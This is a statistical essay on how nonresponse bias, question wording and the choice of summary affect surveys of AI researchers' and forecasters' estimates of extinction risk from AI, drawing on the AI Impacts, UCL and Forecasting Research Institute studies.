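In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, *s* was about 40%, if "worried" means giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparably bad outcome. The table shows what different values of *k* would imply, given the overall response rate of 15%.

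| k | True share who are worried | Response rate of the worried | Response rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 10.5% | 21% |
| 1 (no bias) | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 19.5% | 13% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 11% |
| 6 | 10% | 60% | 10% |

If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as their colleagues, 18% of the field would be worried, less than half of what the survey found. For the true share to be 10%, they would have to be six times as likely to answer. That would mean 60% of them answered an email that didn't mention risk, while only 10% of their colleagues did. A 60% response rate is very hard to believe, because the median in the 199 surveys that Grace cites was 26%. A ratio of 1.5 or 2 is much easier to believe, and would leave between a quarter and a third of researchers worried.

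Missing answers could also make a survey understate the share of researchers who are worried. If worried researchers were half as likely as others to answer, perhaps because they were tired of surveys that lead to nothing, the true share would be 57%.

The median of 5% is more vulnerable to nonresponse bias than the share of worried researchers. If the 45th percentile of the answers is 5%, then at least 55% of respondents answered 5% or more. The true median is guaranteed to be at least 5% only if those people were no more than about 1.2 times as likely to respond as people with lower estimates. With a stronger bias, the true median could be lower, though we can't tell by how much without the full distribution of answers. The median was the same among people who had hardly thought about the subject, which is some evidence against such a bias. Still, the finding that a substantial minority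 of researchers give 10% or more is easier to defend than the 5% median and deserves more weight.

We can also bound the share of worried researchers without assuming anything about the people who didn't answer. If 15% of the invited researchers responded and 40% of those were worried, then worried respondents make up 6% of everyone invited, unworried respondents make up 9%, and the views of the other 85% are unknown. The true share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the nonrespondents are worried, to 91%, if all of them are.

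Neither extreme is believable. For the true figure to be 6%, every worried researcher on the list would have to have answered, making them about ten times as likely to respond as the rest. But the width of the range shows how much any figure in between depends on assumptions about the researchers who didn't answer. The claim that 40% of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad rests on answers from 15% of the researchers on the list and the assumption that the other 85% hold similar views.

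Without assumptions about the people who didn't answer, the range for the UCL survey is even wider, from 0.1% to 96%. Researchers who worry most about existential risk may have been less likely to answer. If they were only a third as likely as everyone else, their true share would be 8.5% instead of 3%. It would therefore take a strong bias to overturn the finding that few researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry, or to reduce the worried group in the AI Impacts survey to a handful.

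### An audience that selected itself

The Harvard event in March 2026 is an example of very strong selection. The organisers advertised a public lecture about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to people at the university's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list. About 180 people came, and 129 of them filled in the survey before the talk, a response rate of 72%, almost five times that of AI Impacts.

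The high response rate is very weak evidence that the answers reflect wider opinion, because nearly all of the selection happened before anyone handed out a survey, when people chose to spend an evening on a talk with that title. A response rate measures only how many of the people invited to answer did so. For example, a survey of a chess club's members could have a 100% response rate without showing how many people in general like chess.

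*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also compares its audience with two other groups that were shown the same sentence, the May 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Among the 89 audience members who completed both surveys, 93% agreed with the statement before the talk. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in a 2024 survey, and 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in a national poll in July 2023.

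We can put these numbers into the formula to estimate how strongly the event selected for agreement. If the audience came from a population like the undergraduates, people who agreed with the statement were about 20 times as likely to end up in the sample as people who didn't. If it came from a population like the voters, the ratio was about six. These estimates are rough because only four of the 89 were undergraduates, half worked outside academia, and opinion had time to change between the surveys.

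Even so, the scale helps in judging the AI Impacts survey. For the true share to be 10% rather than the survey's 40%, worried researchers would have to have been six times as likely as others to take part. A questionnaire about "the future of AI progress" that paid $50 would have had to select for worry about as strongly as a public lecture on why AI will kill everyone, if we compare the lecture's audience with the national poll. If the public had become more worried by 2026, the lecture selected for worry less strongly than this estimate, and a sixfold difference in the survey looks even less likely.

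### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent evidence in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. The journal version of the 2023 study appeared in October 2025 and covers only the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Until the 2024 results are published, outsiders can check the series' extinction figures only up to 2023.

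If a later survey found the same median with a higher response rate, that would be modest evidence against a large bias from missing answers. It would also help to know whether people who answered only after the last reminder gave lower estimates than those who answered at once, because late respondents are probably more like the people who never reply.

The survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If it reflects the whole field, that is a large change from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 35% preferred slower progress. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reported that another 27% of the 2023 respondents were content with the current pace, and that 15.6% wanted *much* faster progress, about three times as many as wanted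 much slower progress.

A majority could also appear without anyone changing their mind. If 35% of researchers still want slower progress, and they were about twice as likely as their colleagues to take part in the new survey, about 52% of the answers would come from them. An invitation that mentions catastrophic risk might easily produce a difference that large. Selection could therefore produce a headline of "more than half" much more easily than one of, say, 80%, which would require supporters of a slowdown to be more than seven times as likely to answer.

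The questions also differ. AI Impacts asked about the pace of AI progress as a whole. A question that combines "slow" and "stop" and covers only the most advanced systems could draw support even from people who want AI research in general to speed up. A change in opinion is still quite plausible, because AI advanced a great deal in those three years. To measure it, a survey team would need to ask authors from the same six venues the 2023 question, with the same invitation and payment, and report how many answered.

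## How far does the form of the question move the answer?

A survey could mislead even if every AI researcher answered it, because its wording could push them towards high or low numbers. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 by writing several versions of their extinction question and giving each respondent one at random. Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance, so any difference between their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording.

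### Four ways to ask about the worst outcome

Respondents to each version gave a single probability covering both extinction and similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The general version included any such outcome caused by future AI advances. The second included only outcomes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI systems. The third was the general version with a 100-year limit.

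Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question. It asked them to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Thomas Dietterich's complaint about having to assume such machines applies only to this question. The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

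| Version | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The second row looks like a mistake. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, since a dictator or terrorist group could also cause either with an AI that obeys every order. It is inconsistent to think the narrower event is more likely than the broader one, yet the median answer to the narrower question was twice as high.

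A difference of four percentage points between the groups was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%. People who estimate percentages tend to pick round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half of a group answers 10% or more. In the general version 47% did so, and in the loss-of-control version 51% did. With groups of this size, chance alone could easily produce that difference. The result also doesn't show that any researcher was inconsistent, because nobody answered both versions.

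Still, the loss-of-control version also had the higher median in 2022, when about 150 people answered each version. That makes chance a little less likely as the explanation. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine, and so raise people's estimates.

The 100-year limit seems to have lowered some answers, although the median was the same as in the general version. The share answering 10% or more was six points lower, which is more than chance would usually produce. The difference is also in the expected direction, since a catastrophe within 100 years can't be likelier than one at any time.

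The most revealing comparison is with the fourth question, because almost the same people answered it. They gave an average of about 16.6% across the three extinction versions, but only 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes. If anything, the 9% should be the higher figure, because respondents to the fourth question were told to take very powerful AI for granted, and "extremely bad" could cover disasters that leave humanity in charge.

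One possible reason is the format. Someone who has to divide 100% among five outcomes can't put 50% on the worst without lowering the others, while someone filling in a single blank can write 50% without weighing other outcomes. Some respondents may also have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad", which got 18%. Question order may have mattered too, since the extinction question came near the end of the survey, after people had spent some time thinking about what AI might do. The data can't separate these explanations, but the same researchers' average estimate nearly halved when the question changed.

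Answers can also vary when the wording stays the same. The median answer to the "extremely bad" question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A 2019 survey of a similar group, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), used the same five outcomes and got a median of 2%. Part of the difference may be because most of its respondents were considering a weaker kind of AI, one that outperforms the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

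### What the joint wording hides

Because the questions count extinction and disempowerment together, the survey gives only an upper limit on respondents' probability of extinction alone. If people answered consistently, each person's probability of extinction would be no higher than their joint answer, so the median for extinction alone would be at most 5%, but it could be 4% or 0.01%.

Grace combined extinction and disempowerment because she wanted to count scenarios that effectively end humanity even if some people survive. She accepts that this leaves the probability of literal extinction unclear, and thinks some evidence suggests it makes up a small part of the answers. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in open-ended answers, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about issues other than extinction. She also warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead,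 especially if the two terms make people think of different causes.

The choice of outcome can change how much people appear to disagree. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode *#200* (2024), Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described a project with 22 people whom the institute had chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried participants put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which included extinction and an AI-caused loss of at least half the world's population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The worried group put the risk of these outcomes at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

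A 250-fold disagreement almost disappeared when the institute asked the same participants about a different outcome over a different period. Because it changed both together, we can't tell which mattered more. But quoting the sceptics' 0.1% as proof that they think AI is safe would badly misrepresent them.

### Dates that move by decades

Wording had a much larger effect on the AI Impacts survey's questions about when AI will overtake people. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another 774 when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

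The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so one unusual sample doesn't explain it.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest some possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs. Some respondents may also have estimated when companies will actually replace their workers, although the question told them to consider only what is feasible.

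Answers also depend on whether respondents supply years or probabilities. Half of the respondents received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and wrote down how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and wrote down a probability for each. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019, when people who supplied years gave timelines 57% shorter than people who supplied probabilities.

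Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace's team gives them equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore falls between the dates implied by the two groups' answers, about 2040 and about 2057.

The researchers who gave these timelines also estimated the risk of extinction. Changing the format doubled their timelines, and changing "tasks" to "occupations" almost quadrupled them, from 24 years to 93. If wording could change their risk estimates by as much, a median of 5% might have been 10%, or little more than 1%. Dates and probabilities are different, so this is only a guide to the possible scale. But the three versions of the extinction question don't rule out an effect this large, because they all asked for a percentage.

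### Would researchers ever answer "1 in 30 million"?

Karger and colleagues tried a different answer format, though not with AI researchers. Alongside their 2022 forecasting tournament, they surveyed 912 American college graduates. When these graduates answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI.

In a follow-up survey, the researchers first showed people from the same sample ten examples of events with known odds. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then completed the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

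The AI estimate dropped by a factor of 600,000, from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, which is by far the largest wording effect in this literature.

The experiment changed both the examples and the format, so either could explain the result. Seeing a list of very rare events might lead people to think of extinction as very rare too. Or people may use the two scales differently, since percentages usually describe things like elections and rain, while odds of one in a million usually describe lotteries. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested separating these effects by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds.

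The low estimates aren't obviously more accurate than the high ones. Someone who answers 1 in 30 million is claiming that AI is less likely to cause extinction this century than a random newborn is to become president. Few people could defend that figure, or one of exactly 2%, if pressed. Karger said in the 2024 interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so the true risk could be above or below what people report.

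Grace thinks the same effect is unlikely to be a big issue for the 5% median among AI researchers, and gives four reasons.

She first considers people who believe the chance is tiny but feel they should enter a whole number. She argues that they would write 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation, but Karger's college graduates are a counterexample to the broader conclusion. Their median for extinction from all causes was also 5%, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million. People without a settled number in mind may be basing their answer on whatever scale they are given, in which case they have no tiny "real guess" to round.

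Her second argument is that many researchers gave much higher answers. If the people who answered 5% meant a fraction of a percent, there would be many sincere answers above 10% and almost none near 5%, which would be odd. This argument supports the high answers better than it supports the median. In the general version, 53% of respondents answered below 10%. If asking for odds had moved all of them to one in a million, the median would have fallen to one in a million too, even if the other 47% hadn't changed their answers. So the finding that a large minority of researchers see a substantial risk is again more secure than the 5% median, as it was with missing answers.

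Grace also notes that she knows of only one observation of the effect, and that answers given after such prompting might be less reliable than ordinary ones. Both are good reasons to repeat the experiment, but not to assume that researchers are unaffected.

The last argument is the best. People who think about AI risk for a long time will come across other rare events, so if examples of rare events permanently lowered estimates, the respondents who had thought most about AI risk should give the lowest estimates. Those who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought instead gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. But worried people have more reason to think about the subject, which could hide a downward effect.

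AI researchers are also more used to numbers than the average graduate. A member of the institute's staff, replying in a personal capacity below the announcement, guessed that the format would have affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because the experts already had views on these risks and the superforecasters were fluent in probability. A critic replied that "less affected" could describe effects of very different sizes. If the format moved researchers' answers by a factor of two, their median would drop from 5% to 2.5%, and hardly anyone would care. If it moved them by a factor of 600, which is still only a thousandth of its effect on the public, the median would drop to about 1 in 12,000.

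Grace's arguments make a drop of six orders of magnitude among researchers hard to believe. They don't rule out a drop of one or two, which would change how most people read the result. The obvious test is to give a random half of the next survey's respondents the "1 in X" format.

### What one thing most worries you?

O’Donovan and colleagues avoided numerical scales altogether. The UCL survey asked for researchers' greatest worry and gave them an empty box.

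An open question, unlike a list, measures which dangers come to mind unprompted. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that used one in a survey about risks, notes that it stops people from choosing a danger they had never considered until they saw it on the screen. The drawback is that someone then has to sort thousands of sentences into categories.

The UCL team tried topic-modelling software, found it unhelpful, and sorted all 3,718 answers by hand. One researcher first sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The paper gives no figure for how often a second person would have sorted the answers the same way, whereas Cook's climate study had two volunteers rate nearly every abstract.

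| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The headline figure of 3% covers only the existential risk category. The team put worries about whether AI will share human values or stay under human control in a separate, slightly larger category. Safety researchers expect extinction to happen mainly through losing control of AI, so a respondent who wrote "we won't be able to control it" may have had the same fear as one who wrote "human extinction". The first respondent may also have meant something much milder, like the paper's example of an alignment worry, which is about using AI for increasingly important decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests.

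Existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment add up to 8.4%, but one answer could count in several categories, so their combined share could be anywhere from 4% to 8.4%. At 8.4%, the merged category would rank fourth, just behind misinformation. A sceptic could likewise merge malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, which gives a larger share of nearly 25%. Catastrophic worries remain a minority of the answers under any reasonable grouping, but whether they rank sixteenth or fourth depends on how finely the team divided the other answers.

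Some respondents named a cause without specifying the outcome. "Bad actors" could mean people who write fake reviews or people who design a pandemic. Karanam noted that few respondents who worried about misuse said what kind they had in mind. Others were clear, including one who said they were worried about how people use much more "stupid" AI, not about a rogue superintelligence.

The question format changed the order of worries even within this survey. When respondents picked negative effects from a list, the top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. In the open question, privacy got only 4%.

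### How 5% and 3% fit together

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still name misinformation as her greatest worry, because she has already seen it happen, knows people it has harmed and expects more of it soon.

She might also answer the other way if she ranks dangers by expected deaths. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people works out to 400 million expected deaths, far more than any fake video would cause. The UCL question didn't tell people how to weigh likelihood against severity, so the answers mix different ways of ranking dangers.

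The AI Impacts survey shows both patterns in one sample. Its respondents' median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5%. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, misinformation came first, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by extreme concern. The UCL survey got similar answers to similar questions.

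Experts can also be optimistic overall and still see a sizeable risk. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

If the two surveys reached similar populations, we can estimate how common the combination is. About 47% of the AI Impacts respondents gave at least 10% to extinction or disempowerment, while at most 8.4% of the UCL respondents named a worry in the three related categories. At least 38% of researchers would then see a risk of 10% or more and name something else as their greatest worry. (The samples differ, so the exact figure means little.)

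The 3% is good evidence of what occupies researchers' minds, but it doesn't reliably indicate how likely they think extinction is. People regularly worry less about a distant danger than about a likelier and smaller one, even when nobody disputes the size of the risk. Smokers, for example, may worry more about rent than about smoking. A sceptic could reply that anyone who sincerely believed in a 10% chance of human extinction would name it first, so the percentages must be insincere. This is probably partly right, since respondents lose nothing by typing a number into a survey.

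### Is a probability worth asking for?

O'Donovan and colleagues object that a probability hides researchers' diversity and uncertainty, and this objection applies to every version of Grace's question. They also object that a probability leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk, and they prefer surveys that ask scientists to reflect on their own field.

They are right about each individual's uncertainty. One researcher may write 5% after years of thought and another because it seemed a polite way to say "probably not", and the two answers look identical. Their point about diversity is much weaker, because answers that range from zero to well above 50% plainly show disagreement. An open question can't show whether two people who both wrote "misuse" would give probabilities of extinction that differ by a factor of a thousand. Grace's survey also left some room for other concerns,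 through its eleven scenarios and a box where 115 people added their own.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* discusses the consequences for governments, which must decide what speculative dangers deserve attention. It observes that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion.

Grace replies that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that decides to speed up or regulate a technology is already guessing how large its benefits and harms will be. She thinks the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She also says the estimates are rough, and that the right response is usually to study the danger urgently instead of acting on the exact number.

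Karger makes a similar case by comparing risk forecasts with the surveys of professional forecasters that economists have used since the 1960s to track inflation expectations. Published numbers give people a common starting point for explaining why they are more or less worried. But the comparison is too favorable to the risk forecasts. Statistical agencies publish the actual inflation rate every month, so economists, unlike risk forecasters, can learn whether their forecasts are consistently too high.

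How much the question's framing matters depends on what the numbers are used for. Several wordings produced medians of 5% or 10%, which is a good reason to reject the claim that AI researchers dismiss the danger. But these surveys can't give much help to a regulator considering a safety measure that is worth its cost at a 5% risk but not at 0.5%, because nobody has tested whether the researchers' answers would hold up on a different response scale.

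### When the organisers supply the options

Many surveys offer a few set answers instead of a blank to fill in. O'Donovan and colleagues describe one such survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at every kind of task. The survey also found that 77% gave priority to designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit of AGI.

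The first result concerns only one method, so it doesn't show that researchers doubt powerful AI is coming. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. If respondents to the two surveys held similar views, at least 27% of researchers would believe both that AGI is inevitable and that current approaches won't produce it. A person with those views might be very worried about extinction or not worried at all.

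The second result is even weaker evidence about extinction risk. Hardly anyone wants AI with an *unacceptable* balance of risks and benefits, and a researcher could easily want both an acceptable balance and AGI, but the question made respondents choose. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in three could both be in the 77%, so the figure doesn't support either those who warn of extinction or those who dismiss it.

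Fixed answer options caused a public dispute in November 2025, after the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its standing panel of AI experts. The panel had considered three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. A critic objected that no option covered less progress than "slow", and that even "slow" involved a great deal of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots in some homes could make coffee and load the dishwasher.

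One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality *best*, so a world with less progress would still count as slow. The author also said that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. This is a reasonable defence of the options, but it also shows how differently experts can read the same paragraph. If one panellist thinks "slow" means almost no change and another thinks it means something close to AGI, they can give the same answer while forecasting different things.

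The more serious complaint was that the institute had reported a forecast of a vote share as a probability. It had asked panellists what percentage *of the panel* would choose "rapid" as the best match at the end of 2030, but reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two can differ widely, since a candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win.

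A panellist's forecast of the share who will choose "rapid" can be far from the probability they give to "rapid" winning the vote, as three imaginary cases show. The first panellist is sure that progress by 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. She answers 23%, although she sees practically no chance that "rapid" will win. The second sees a 20% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, in which case 95% would choose "rapid", and an 80% chance of slower progress, in which case 5% would. If he averages over the two possibilities, he also answers 23% (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 5). The third has the same beliefs as the second but reports the most likely result, 5%.

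The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its 2026 estimates of an AI catastrophe are separate for slow and rapid progress. Combining them into a single figure requires a probability for each speed of progress, which predicted vote shares don't provide.

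## How should disagreement be summarised, and does it shrink when experts argue?

When a survey closes, its organisers have to reduce hundreds of answers to a few numbers, and different summaries of the same answers can differ several-fold. Suppose ten experts give these probabilities of extinction from AI, in per cent:

0.01, 0.1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50, 90

The median is 5%, the mean is 18.2%, and four of the ten experts answered at least 10%. The geometric mean of odds, converted back into a probability, is 3.7%. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.25 and 90% becomes 9. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten experts' odds.

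A campaigner could truthfully report that the average expert estimate is 18%, and a sceptic could just as truthfully report that it is below 4%. The table shows how each summary changes when one expert at either end becomes more extreme.

| Summary | Original answers | Lowest answer becomes 1 in a million | Highest answer becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 18.2% | 18.2% | 19.1% |
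| Geometric mean of odds | 3.7% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Share answering 10% or more | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers. The two highest account for 77% of it, and the other eight have a mean of 5.3%. Changing an answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million barely changes the mean, although the new estimate is a hundred times smaller.

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to answers near 0% or 100%, which is a problem if people give them carelessly. A single answer of 0% makes the whole result 0%, even if every other expert says 90%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, ran into this problem when reanalysing the AI Impacts forecasts of when machines will overtake human workers. One fix is to raise every answer below a chosen floor to that floor. In the ten-expert example, a floor of 0.1% raises the result from 3.7% to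 4.6%, and a floor of 1% raises it to 7.1%. Adamczewski decided against this method for headline results because the choice of floor is subjective and makes a huge difference.

The median is much steadier, but it would be the same if the four experts who answered 10% or more had all said 99%. The share answering 10% or more depends on the choice of threshold and counts answers of 10% and 90% as the same.

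None of the four summaries measures how closely the experts agree. Ten experts who all answered 18.2% would have the same mean as this divided group. If four experts answered 10% and six answered 9%, the share at or above 10% would still be 40%, even though all ten would agree closely.

### Measuring agreement

The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers. In the example it runs from 1% to 20%, which is a factor of 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A logarithmic scale makes sense here because equal distances on it represent equal ratios. Answers of 0.01% and 1% differ by a factor of 100, while 50% and 90% differ by less than a factor of two, yet on an ordinary scale the first gap looks tiny beside the second.

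The median forecast in the reanalysis gave a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2048, but a quarter of the experts put that chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. Few readers who saw only the median would guess how far apart the experts were. Adamczewski considers showing this range one of the clearest improvements that AI Impacts could make to its reports.

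A simpler measure is the share of answers within a factor of three of the median. In the example, that range is 1.7% to 15%, and only three of the ten experts gave answers within it. The factor of three is arbitrary, so organisers should choose it before they see the data.

Neither measure shows whether opinions are spread smoothly or split into two camps. To test for camps, an analyst can take the logarithms of the answers, fit one bell-shaped curve to them and then two, and check whether the second curve improves the fit by more than chance would. Zeros have no logarithm and need separate treatment. The analyst also has to allow for people's preference for round numbers, because clusters of answers at 1% and 10% can look like two camps. Ten answers are far too few for this test, though these ten don't look like two camps.

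Even when two camps do appear, they may depend on the question. When Adamczewski looked at the chance that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2080 or 2100, there was a large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The forecasts for every *task* showed no such split, although AI Impacts had assigned the two questions at random. (Each respondent supplied only three points, so the clusters also depend on the curves fitted to them.)

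### Four months of debate

A summary describes disagreement at one moment. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know what happens to it when people argue, and in June 2022 it began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives these two numbers the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI, so there must have been more than 80.)

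*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and could revise their answers after a discussion. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and everyone debated and revised again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

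The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and encouraged explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The incentive to be accurate was weakest on human extinction, the question that interests us most, because nobody would be alive to receive a prize for predicting it correctly.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
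| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The groups seem to disagree mainly about whether an AI catastrophe will happen. Dividing the second row by the first suggests that, if one does, the specialists see a 25% chance that it kills everyone and the superforecasters see an 18% chance. (This is only a rough guide, because the ratio of two medians needn't match what any one person thinks.)

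Debate hardly closed the gap between the two groups. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate overall on questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their record so far does not show which to trust.

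People who cite the tournament sometimes leave out the disagreement between specialists and superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues write that its forecasters estimated "roughly a 3% chance" of extinction from AI, but that is only the specialists' median. Reporting both medians would still hide the disagreement among the superforecasters, whose answers differ by many orders of magnitude in the tournament's published data.

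Critics thought the debate was too shallow to change anyone's mind. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people considered recent AI advances hype, and that he was unprepared to argue with them.

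### Eight weeks on a single question

When these criticisms appeared in July 2023, the institute had already run a follow-up on AI risk. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. The participants were the 22 people, 11 worried and 11 sceptical, whose views about the next 1,000 years were much closer than their views about this century.

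The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Participants debated on an online forum and had a video call with a member of the other side every two weeks. On each call, they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

The main question was whether AI will cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Losing control to AI didn't count unless it led to one of these outcomes. One worried participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think an AI takeover was more likely to fall outside this definition.

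| | Worried: start | Worried: end | Sceptics: start | Sceptics: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Lowest answer | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| Highest answer | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |

The sceptics' median rose towards the other side's, but their mean fell, so whether they moved closer depends on which summary is used. The gap between the two sides' medians shrank by a fifth when measured in percentage points, but by only about 7% in orders of magnitude.

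Some of that movement had nothing to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to talk about regulation.

The organisers recruited sceptics who put the probability of extinction below 1% and worried people whom they expected to put it above 10%, which left out people in between. So the lack of overlap between the two groups' answers is not evidence that the field has two camps.

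### What the two sides disagreed about

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had simply misunderstood each other, because both could summarise the other's arguments well. This also counts against the suggestion in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that scepticism comes mainly from unfamiliarity with safety research. The sceptics had read a series of essays on the subject, and most had attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk, but their median afterwards was still 0.12%.

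The project is a much weaker test of the opposite suggestion, that worried people haven't listened to good sceptics. The organisers assigned the background reading to the sceptics, who also put in more than twice as many hours as the worried participants. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of the worried participants and helped choose the sceptics' reading.

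The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds about 2100. The organisers judged each crux by how much it would change estimates on average, allowing for how likely each answer was. They give the example of a worried participant who starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance that some event will happen by 2030. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to her present view:

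0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

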